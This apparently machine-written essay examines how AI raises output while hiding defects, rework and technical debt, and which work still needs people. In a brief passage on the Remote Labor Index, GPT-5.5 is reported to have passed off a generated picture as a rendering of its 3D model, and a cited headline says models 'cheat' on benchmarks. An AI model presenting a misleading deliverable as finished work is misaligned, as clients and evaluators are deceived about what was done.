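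## How rising output can hide falling quality

An insurer that counts its paid claims can see where work gets stuck, but not how many of the payments were right. Suppose a team starts using AI and its monthly output rises from 100 units to 180, while the share of defective units rises from 5% to 12%. Repairing a defect takes as much work as producing four units. The team's quality-adjusted output, meaning what remains after it has paid for repairs, is

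output × (1 − defect rate × repair cost).

Before AI, this was 100 × (1 − 0.05 × 4) = 80 units. With AI, it is 180 × (1 − 0.12 × 4) = 93.6 units, a gain of 17%, even though total output rose 80%.

If each repair cost more than about 4.8 units, the team would have been better off without AI. But AI may make repairs cheaper. If it cut the cost of each repair from four units to two, the gain would be 71%. So the team can't judge the gain from output alone. It also needs the defect rate and the repair cost, which it usually learns much later.

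### Why the gain looks larger at first

If only a third of the defects in both the old and the new work have surfaced when the team measures its gain, the gain appears to be 62%. Comparing this month's work with last year's is even more misleading, because last year's defects have probably all surfaced by now. The gain then appears to be 89%, more than the rise in output.

| Defects found so far in the new work | Apparent gain if the same share has surfaced in the old work | Apparent gain if all the old defects have surfaced |
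|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 125% |
| A third | 62% | 89% |
| Two thirds | 41% | 53% |
| All | 17% | 17% |

The team may also have chosen a poor measure of output. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose the refund shop wants satisfied customers and counts closed requests as a proxy. If it pays a bonus for each closed request, a clerk can earn more by sending quick, unhelpful replies. When a customer writes back to complain, the clerk can close that request too and earn a second bonus.

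AI can make a measure less reliable even if nobody sets a target. Long reports and large code changes used to take a lot of effort, so people rarely produced worthless ones, and counting them gave a rough idea of how much useful work a team had done. Now that AI can produce them with little effort, the count can rise without any increase in value, much as lines of code have risen far more than software releases. Counting failures can also mislead, because a flat revert rate, like the one at the company that doubled its output, doesn't include faults that nobody has noticed yet.

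Repair work may also fall on someone else. If a second team does the repairs in the example, its workload rises from 20 units a month to 86.4, while the first team reports an 80% gain. There are signs of this in software. Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, examined 11,097 public code projects and estimated that adopting AI agents increased the depth of review by 5.3%. The increase is small, but it falls on reviewers rather than on the people who use the agents. Extra work can also fall on whoever maintains the output years later, which is where most research on hidden burdens has looked.

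### Technical debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that work now but make later changes harder. For example, Claude Code once wrote code for ArchiveBox, a public software project, that loaded a data file and silently ignored any error. The program kept running, but anyone who later wondered why some data was missing would have found no error message to explain it. The project fixed the problem within hours.

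Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for such problems in about 302,600 commits that five AI coding tools made to 6,299 public projects. They ran automated checkers on the code just before and after each commit, so they could trace every new problem to its commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems they found, 89% made the code harder to maintain, 6% were errors that could make a program fail, and 5% were possible security weaknesses.

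The AI tools removed slightly more maintainability problems than they introduced, but introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed. About 23% of the problems they introduced were still in the latest version of the code. The share was nearly the same for problems more than nine months old as for those less than three months old, which suggests that developers fix most problems early or not at all.

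Some serious errors take weeks to fix. In Firecrawl, a tool that collects text from websites, an agent called Devin used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed the error 42 days later. A team that counted only the defects fixed in the first month would have missed it.

The figures from Liu and colleagues cover only commits with a visible AI label, so they can't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems. Two of the researchers also examined a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the problems the checkers reported were not real.

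*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) matched 518 public projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over time. Where agents were the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% on average and lines added by 77%. Projects that already used AI in their code editors saw no clear increase in either.

Code quality fell in both kinds of project. Warnings from an automated checker rose by about 18%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%. The estimates adjust for the amount of code, so the projects' growth shouldn't explain these increases.

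The benefits also appeared earlier than the drawbacks. In projects new to AI, commits more than doubled in the month the projects adopted agents, then fell back. The complexity score was up 21% in that month and about 49% five months later. A team that judged its agents after one month would have seen them at their most productive, when less than half of the extra complexity had appeared.

However, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences in warnings and complexity existed before the projects adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused the whole increase. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, and newer agents may write simpler code.

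Some teams seem to avoid much of the decline in quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal et al., 2026) divided the same projects by whether they kept written instructions for AI tools, such as coding rules, alongside their code. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them, while commits rose by roughly a third in both groups. The paper presents this result only as a hypothesis. The files themselves may not make the difference, since careful teams may be more likely both to write instructions and to review code properly. A company with many projects could test this cheaply by adding instructions to a random half of them.

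### Studies that find no maintenance penalty

If AI makes code harder to maintain, another developer should take longer to change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then extended one of these versions, chosen at random, without AI. They took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI.

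This experiment is the most direct evidence on maintainability, but it dates from late 2024, when most assistants suggested code or answered questions rather than doing whole tasks. A single handover also can't show what happens to a project after hundreds of changes. Borg works for CodeScene, which developed the quality score the experiment used, though the completion-time result doesn't depend on that score.

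*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 agent-created files with 508 human-created files from the same 100 projects, following them for at least six months after they were merged. In the first month, the agent-created files received about half as many changes as the human-created ones, although the gap later narrowed. Over the whole period, the agent-created files received 181 bug fixes and the human-created files received 284.

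Fewer fixes could mean better code, but as Sawada and colleagues point out, it could also mean that developers avoid code they find hard to understand, or that nobody runs it. People made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files, so the work of understanding the agents' code in these projects fell mostly to people.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from five agents and from people for 90 days after projects merged them.

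| Who wrote the pull request | Share later reverted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain, and they differed in opposite directions. Possible security weaknesses appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests overall, compared with 4.6% of people's, but the rate varied widely between agents and was 9.5% for Claude Code. Its typical pull request was several times larger than the others', which gave it more room for mistakes.

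The question of whether "AI code" is worse than human code may therefore be too broad. A firm would learn more by comparing how the tools it uses perform on its own work. Kraishan's ranking is a poor substitute, because developers chose which agent to use for which task and the pull requests date from before August 2025. The revert counts may also include some reversals of other changes to the same file.

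These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Reverts and bug fixes reflect faults that somebody has already noticed, while a high complexity score predicts that later changes will take more work. That prediction could be wrong if agents make most of those changes and handle complicated code well. On present evidence, agents probably do make many projects more complicated, but nobody has shown that the extra complexity adds more work than the agents save. Repeating Borg and colleagues' experiment with today's agents and several handovers instead of one would help settle this.

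Other kinds of work are harder to study in this way. A public code project keeps a record of every change, and software can scan the code for common faults. An insurer may have no comparable record of how its claims letters were written or corrected, so it could build up similar problems and be much less likely to notice them.

### Books and office documents

A fall in average quality doesn't always mean a loss. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate that monthly releases of new e-books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025. According to the website FlowingData, Amazon said its figures did not show this much growth but would not share them. In a sample of more than 50,000 books, an AI detector found almost no AI text in those from 2022, but found it in more than 60% of new books during 2025.

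Reimers and Waldfogel judged a book's quality mainly by how many readers had rated it, and also by its sales rank and average star rating. Average quality fell, but the number of moderately successful books rose because there were so many more books.

An earlier version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* estimated that books with AI text raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The newer version says only that the increase was modest. The number of ratings a book gets is also a better measure of usage than of quality, since a good book that few people discover will have few ratings. Whichever version is right, the number of new titles is a very poor guide to how much readers gained.

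Most of the gap between books with and without AI text came from differences in which authors used AI. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had fewer readers, were more likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only about a third of the gap remained.

Readers can easily ignore a bad book, but an employee often has to deal with a bad report from a colleague. In 2025 researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but has little substance. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each case took about two hours to deal with. It estimates the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million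 a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

These two costs match if only the 40% of employees who received workslop lose $186 a month. If every employee lost that much, the annual total would be about $22 million. The cost added by AI is also much lower. AB magazine quotes one of the researchers as saying that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than the work would have taken if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, AI adds only about $31.

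The survey also relies on people's memories of how long they spent and their guesses about whether a colleague used AI. BetterUp has an interest in reporting large numbers, because its summary of the survey promotes its platform as a solution. The survey is fair evidence that many office workers believe they are cleaning up after other people's use of AI. It doesn't show that they lose more time than the senders save, because nobody asked the senders to record the time they saved.

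### Misjudging one's own gains

People using AI can be wrong about how much it helps them. In an early 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

The slowdown itself is now out of date, since AI tools have improved a great deal. METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown.

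METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial can't show by how much.

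Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they did something else while they waited. Some said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI. A trial that measures only time would not detect this difference, so even a reliable estimate of the speed-up would not have shown how much AI helped.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about both the speed and the value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

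AI can speed up a task by more than it raises the value of a person's work, because people take on different work when it becomes easy. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour. The chart would have taken her ten hours by hand, and she wouldn't have made it without AI. She is ten times as fast on that task, but if the chart is worth the same to her project as two hours of her usual work, she has only doubled the value of that hour.

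A similar problem affects estimates from records of AI use. METR (2026) asked an AI to judge how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions, run by seven METR employees, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13 across the employees. The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially smaller.

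The survey's answers about value may be too high as well. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

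People may still gain from AI, but a firm shouldn't rely on its staff's estimates of how much time they save. A refund clerk who no longer has to write replies may feel much faster, even if she handles the same number of requests and more customers write back.

### Measures that would reveal a hidden loss

Blind grading can detect a fall in quality before anyone complains. A firm takes random samples of work from before and after it introduced AI, removes the dates and any mention of AI, and mixes the samples together. An experienced person then grades each piece without knowing which period it came from. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defects from 5% to 12%, the firm needs roughly 250 pieces from each period. This assumes the grader spots every defect, so in practice the firm should use more.

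The sample should include human work, so that the AI isn't blamed for failing a standard that people often fail too. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of public projects to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, along with 296 AI-written ones. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore scores each AI model relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

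The study also shows why a firm shouldn't rely on automated tests alone. LeadDev, which describes the review as blind, reports that the maintainers would have rejected half to two thirds of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, depending on the model.

A grader can find only the faults that are visible on inspection. To catch the rest, a firm needs to count defects as they surface later and compare batches of work at the same age. In the example at the start of this section, once a third of the defects have surfaced, the new work has a defect rate of 4%, compared with 1.7% for the old work at the same age. The new rate is 2.4 times the old one, so the team can see the problem long before it has found every defect. If it knows from experience that a third of defects surface in the first month, it can multiply the 4% by three to predict a final rate of 12%.

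This prediction is too low if AI's mistakes take longer to surface than people's, which may well happen when the work looks polished. So the team should count again after three months and after a year, and treat the gain as provisional until then.

A firm can reveal rework that falls on other people by subtracting the time it takes from the output of the team that produced the original work. Everyone who corrects a piece of work records which output they corrected and how long it took. In the example, this lowers the first team's reported output from 180 units to 93.6, even if another team does all the repairs. Liu and colleagues did part of this for code when they traced each problem to the commit that introduced it. A refund shop could do the same by linking every complaint and reversal to the original decision and the version of the model that made it.

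Goodhart's law also applies to charging for rework, because a team charged for its mistakes has a reason to dispute them or discourage colleagues from reporting them. The firm should therefore have someone outside the team decide what counts as a defect, and use blind grading to check for faults nobody reported.

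## Which kinds of work resist scaling without people

A firm that tracks its defects and rework will find that some jobs go well without people and others don't. Before it keeps people on a job, it should ask whether anybody would still want a person there if a system did the work equally well. Nobody cares who adds up an invoice, so a firm needs people for that only while systems get it wrong. But someone who buys a ticket to a violin recital wants to watch a violinist, however good the models get.

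Work can resist automation because nobody can write down what good work is, because mistakes surface late, because rare cases can do great damage, or because someone has to be physically present. All four obstacles come from limits on what AI systems can do or on what a firm can find out about them, so they may disappear. Work valued because a person did it resists for longer. The law also reserves some decisions for people, which the next section covers.

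### Whole projects and single tasks

Two tests published in October 2025 differed widely on how much professional work AI can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals averaging 14 years' experience. Graders compared the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which, and the best models came close to the experts.

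*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 whole freelance projects, such as designing a building or animating an advertisement. Each project came with the client's brief and the necessary files. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to what a professional had delivered. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

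The freelance projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and many required several types of files that had to match each other. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web searches. A firm could therefore find that AI does most individual tasks nearly as well as its staff, but still be unable to give it a whole project.

Agents have improved quickly since then. In under eight months, the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* later reported that the top models scored around 20%. OpenAI's newest model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on an internal successor to GDPval, according to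 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, which doesn't give the score.

A 15.8% success rate may not save a client any money. The average project cost $633 when a professional did it. If a client tried the agent on every project and hired a professional whenever it failed, the client would save about 0.158 × $633 = $100 per project in professional fees. But the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and somebody would also have to judge the result. The client would do better to use the agent only for the kinds of project it usually completes. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

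Some of the failures look easier to fix than others. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% (a project could have more than one fault). Software can check for a missing file or a video that stops halfway more easily than it can tell whether a logo looks amateurish.

The time a freelance project had taken professionals did not predict whether agents would succeed at it, although task length matters a great deal in METR's software tests. Agents could do some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly.

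The index also leaves out much of the work that seems most likely to need people, including physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and work that involves talking to clients. However, it excludes some programming that agents may do well. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page rates the benchmark "Not enough info", and outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects.

Results from other recent tests vary so widely that they could support almost any view. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work from their own research group. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the 11 tasks included graphic design and short research articles. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks with verifiable results. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour assignments in banking, corporate law and consulting.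 Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most.

| Test | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Assignments in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |
| Hong and colleagues | Share of a marking scheme met on 11 tasks | 65% |
| Snorkel AI | Tasks passed outright | 45.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole projects as good as a professional's | around 20% |
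| Kan and colleagues | Long tasks in 11 high-value fields | 12% |

Partial credit explains some of the differences. The top model on Snorkel AI's test passed 45.9% of tasks but scored 77.4% when it received credit for partly correct work. A model that meets 65% of a marking scheme may not have finished any task to a standard an employer would accept. Mantell and Stewart conclude that AI cannot yet do Epoch's work.

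The results for law show why a list of safe occupations is unreliable. Every model scored zero on the GDPx law tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, but the best model scored 75.5% on Mercor's test, a third of which covers corporate law or a closely related subject. The difference must come mostly from the tasks and the marking. Tamindir also reports that the GDPx tasks were written by start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and such firms benefit when models still have something to learn.

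Even a very high score on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or Mercor's test would leave some doubt about whether AI can do the work without people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in these tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. In most jobs, however, part of the work is finding out what the client needs.

### Standards nobody can write down

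Mazeika and colleagues first tried to grade each freelance project against a detailed checklist, but gave this up because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. For example, Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

A firm can test whether its work depends on an unwritten standard by having two experienced employees judge the same hundred outputs separately, then having a newcomer judge them using only a written checklist. If the experienced employees agree with each other far more often than with the newcomer, they share a standard that the checklist doesn't contain. If the experienced employees often disagree with each other too, the firm may have no common standard for a system to meet.

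The sample used to measure agreement between evaluators should contain roughly as many good outputs as bad ones. Scale Labs reports that its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every early project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate matched people's on older models, but the judge then accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a proper rendering of its poor 3D model. A judge could discover this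 only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

Catalini and colleagues doubt that unwritten standards will keep people necessary for long. They argue that AI keeps turning previously unmeasured things into data, and that much of human intuition may be information that machines haven't yet learned to use. The AI judge's results give this view some support, because it ranked the models in nearly the right order even though it misjudged how good they were. A later judge could also learn from evaluators' verdicts. A firm should therefore repeat the checklist test with each new generation of models instead of assuming that taste will always need a person.

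Research has unwritten standards too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

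This supports the idea that research judgement is harder to automate than the programming that research involves. But two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge harshly anyone who answers their question differently. A stronger test would mix agents' papers with human researchers' papers on the same questions and have reviewers assess them without knowing who wrote each one.

### Late and rare mistakes

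Suppose an insurer sends out 10,000 pension forecasts a month, 1% of them are wrong, and customers start to notice only after 18 months. The insurer will have sent 1,800 wrong forecasts before the first complaint. It will probably have changed models several times by then, so the complaints will be about a system it no longer uses. A human adviser with the same feedback delay can at least build up a record over a career.

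The adviser isn't necessarily better, because people also learn slowly when they find out late whether they were right. Someone with 20 years' experience may have been repeating the same mistake the whole time. Long delays mainly prevent a firm from showing that a system is good enough, but the firm can still use it, which is why Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate such work anyway.

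The insurer can shorten the delay by testing the system on old cases with known outcomes. This works well for pension forecasts, because the right answer can be calculated. It works less well for loans, because a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell whether a system that accepted different applicants would have done better. If the old cases were public, the model's training data may also include their outcomes.

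Rare exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose a customer of the refund shop writes that her lamp caught fire. The system follows the refund rules and pays her $80, but nobody learns that the shop is selling a dangerous lamp. If one message in 100,000 is like this and missing it costs $200,000, the average loss is $2 per refund, twice the $1 the shop saves by dropping a clerk's approval.

To test for this, the shop could collect its strangest and most expensive cases from the past ten years, write new versions of them and add them to the ordinary queue. If the system passes 80% of these to a person, the average loss falls to 40 cents per refund and dropping the approval saves money. The shop should give clerks the same cases, since people also miss rare errors.

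AI agents still often need human help with longer tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system for research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failures, so unaided successes must be an even smaller share of all attempts. If 70% of attempts succeeded, for example, fewer than 35% succeeded without help.

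However, the help may have been brief, and one person can support many agents if each needs only a few minutes of her time. OpenAI's figure is good evidence against removing people from such tasks altogether, but it doesn't show how many people a firm would need.

### Work that has to happen somewhere

A refund system can read a customer's message and look at her photograph, but it can't open the box when she returns a lamp. If a skilled person could do the whole job over a video call, physical presence isn't the obstacle, and something else is keeping AI from doing it. Otherwise, the next question is how much the place and the objects vary. A machine in a warehouse can open identical boxes all day, while a repairer who visits customers works in a different kitchen each time.

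Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that robots still struggle in places that nobody has arranged for them, with driverless cars a notable exception. Those cars now operate on a large scale although streets aren't orderly, so varied surroundings can't be an absolute barrier. But a car only has to move around and avoid hitting things, while a repair robot would have to handle them.

Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, is the observation that physical tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, can require far more computing than mental tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. This suggests that plumbers may keep their work longer than analysts, but how long depends on progress in robotics, which tests of office work don't measure.

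### When people want a person

People still pay to watch chess champions play, although cheap software beats them all. Catalini and colleagues expect more work of this kind, in which the value comes from status, human connection or bringing people together. Similarly, an employee would probably value a letter of condolence less if she learned that her employer had automated it, even if every word were the same.

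People's preference for dealing with a human is easy to overestimate, even in persuasive work such as fundraising and debate, which many would say depends on human connection. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

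One explanation is that donors care about the cause, not about who asks them. If so, a fundraiser's warmth is only a means to a donation, and a system can replace it with something that works better. The fundraising result shows that work can involve a lot of human contact without depending on it, and the experiments with job interviews and mammograms in an earlier section suggest the same. The result doesn't show that people would choose to speak to an AI, or that they would still give once every charity used one.

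A refund shop could find out what its customers want by offering them a choice between an immediate answer from the system and a clerk after a ten-minute wait, and then varying the wait. This is more reliable than a survey, because people who say they prefer a person may not be willing to wait for one. The shop should look at complicated cases separately, since customers who would let a system refund a lamp may want a person when they have lost $2,000. It should also ask people why they chose the clerk, because those the system had failed before may change their minds when it improves.

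The freelance website Upwork offers some evidence about how much clients care who does their work. Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the categories most exposed to language models, freelancers' education, job history, ratings and profiles became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

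Clients in those categories seem to care a little less about who does the work and a little more about the price. But that may be because AI makes it easy to write an impressive profile, so clients have stopped believing what they read. Every freelancer in the study was a person, so the results can't show whether clients would have been equally happy with no person doing the work.

### Firms that removed people from customer service

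Both sides of the debate over automating customer service cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, Klarna said that its AI assistant, after one month in use, was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human agent.

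Klarna kept the assistant, though news reports often treat this as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 it said the system was doing the work of 853 agents. By the company's own figures, the system took on more of the total work while Klarna brought back some people for customers who wanted or needed them. Klarna has an interest in looking efficient to investors, and the figure is an estimate of how many more people it would have employed without the system.

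Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls. The bank workers' union said calls were actually rising and staff were working overtime. In August the bank apologised, saying that it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant.

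The bank seems to have misjudged how much work remained, not whether the system could answer a call. It could have avoided this by keeping the staff for a few months while it counted the calls that still reached them, including repeat calls from people the system hadn't helped. Union pressure made this case unusually visible. A firm with no union might have made the same mistake and quietly let customers wait.

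Cases where the removal of people lasted are harder to find, because nobody announces them. Clients who no longer need a translator, for example, just stop advertising for one. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the number of writing projects on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, and translation projects by 20%, by an outside company's count. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts worth $500 or less. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects.

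AI probably didn't cause all of the decline. The 19.1% fall across the whole market suggests that some clients were spending less or going elsewhere, and Siddiq and Zhang estimate that demand in the most exposed categories fell by only about 7%. The figures also don't measure whether the clients who left were satisfied with AI's work. Still, small writing jobs are a plausible example of work from which people have been removed for good, because the client can read the result in a minute and a bad one does little harm.

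Larger jobs seem to be holding up better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Huxiu reports that average income per generative AI contract on Upwork fell 13% in a year. Both can be true if AI-related projects pay more than others but less than they used to.

Waymo's cars have also run without drivers for years, and some software teams rely on strong tests instead of human review. These cases aren't a random sample of firms that removed people, so they can't show how often removal succeeds. But they suggest that firms should expect different results for different parts of the same job. A bank's system may handle balance enquiries indefinitely without staff but still need a person to talk to a customer whose card has been stolen.

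### Why resistant work takes a growing share of spending

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres kept needing more money. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven string quartet as they did in his time. But their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, which rises as workers in those jobs produce more. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with goods that factories make ever faster. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

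Suppose a lamp and a violin lesson each take an hour of work, everyone earns the same hourly wage, and people buy one lesson for every lamp. Lessons then take half of all spending. If workers learn to make a lamp in six minutes, a lesson costs as much as ten lamps. People who still buy one of each spend 10/11, or about 91%, of their money on lessons.

People are still better off. A hundred hours of work used to produce 50 lamps and 50 lessons, and now it produces about 91 of each. "Disease" is therefore a misleading name. Lessons take a larger share because lamps have become cheap, and people can afford more of both.

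The result depends on how easily buyers replace one product with the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this too, and the spending ratio is

spending on lessons / spending on lamps = P^(1 − σ),

where σ is the elasticity and P is the price of a lesson in lamps, assuming equal spending when both cost the same. The table uses P = 10.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on lessons |
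|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9% |

Work that still needs people takes up a growing share of the economy only if the elasticity of substitution between it and automated work is below 1. Above 1, people switch to the cheaper automated product, and the work that needs people shrinks to a small share. For example, a language student might replace most of her lessons with an AI tutor, but she probably wouldn't accept a substitute for a nurse.

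AI could also weaken the cost disease in a way that earlier machines didn't. In Baumol and Bowen's account, pay for musicians rises because productive industries compete for workers. If AI makes office workers more productive, banks will pay more and nursing homes will have to do the same. If AI replaces office workers, many of them will look for jobs in nursing homes, and pay there may rise slowly or even fall. Resistant work would then stay cheaper because the people doing it would earn less.

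*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) applies a similar idea to physical work. It assumes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks and that the elasticity of substitution between physical and mental work is 1. Under these assumptions, people who do the physical work keep a constant share of all income, however much computing power grows. That share is half in the paper's numerical example.

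The conclusion follows from the assumption that some tasks are impossible to automate. If they merely take a lot of computing power, machines eventually take them over as capacity grows. In Bara's example, this takes 92 years for physical work and 11.5 for mental work. These numbers appear to rest on a unit error. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² operations per second but then uses the same number for a whole year, which has about 31.5 million seconds. Correcting this cuts the estimate for physical work to about six years. The example also covers only half a million workers, so its numbers are not useful forecasts.

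A growing share of spending doesn't guarantee more jobs or better pay. Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's Amodei that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. For that to keep everyone employed, customers would have to buy ten times as much of the product. They might if the product were legal advice that most people can't afford today.

Pay depends partly on how much skill the remaining work requires. Gans cites research by Autor and fellow economist Neil Thompson, who argue that removing the simple parts of a job leaves work that fewer people can do, so pay can rise while employment falls. Removing the difficult parts has the opposite effect, because more people can compete for the job.

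The same arithmetic applies inside a firm. In the refund shop, a clerk's ten minutes cost $5 per refund, and $1 of that pays for her approval. If AI does the preparation for five cents, the total falls to $1.05 and the approval's share rises from 20% to 95%. The approval still costs $1, so its larger share is no reason to drop it, though a manager who looks only at shares will want to.

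## Who pays when unsupervised systems fail, and what the law requires

A firm can save money by dropping an approval step and still cause a larger loss to others, because it counts only the losses it bears. Suppose a company uses AI to write a million background reports a year on people who want to rent a flat. As in the earlier example, 2% are wrong, each error costs the company $500, and a $10 check that catches 70% of errors saves it $7 on average. But each error also costs the applicant $2,500, because she loses the flat and has to pay for somewhere else to stay. Dropping the check therefore saves the company $3 per report but costs applicants an average of $35.

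Checking every report would cost $10 million and prevent $42 million of losses. The company skips the checks, which leaves it $3 million better off and applicants $35 million worse off. Applicants would pay for the checks themselves, but the landlord chooses the company, and many applicants never find out why they lost the flat.

Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision an externality. Catalini and colleagues consider externalities the main market failure in the use of AI agents. Firms keep the gains from unverified work while others carry much of the risk. The problem tends to be smaller when the person harmed is also the customer, since someone the refund shop treats badly can buy her next lamp elsewhere.

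### Making the firm pay

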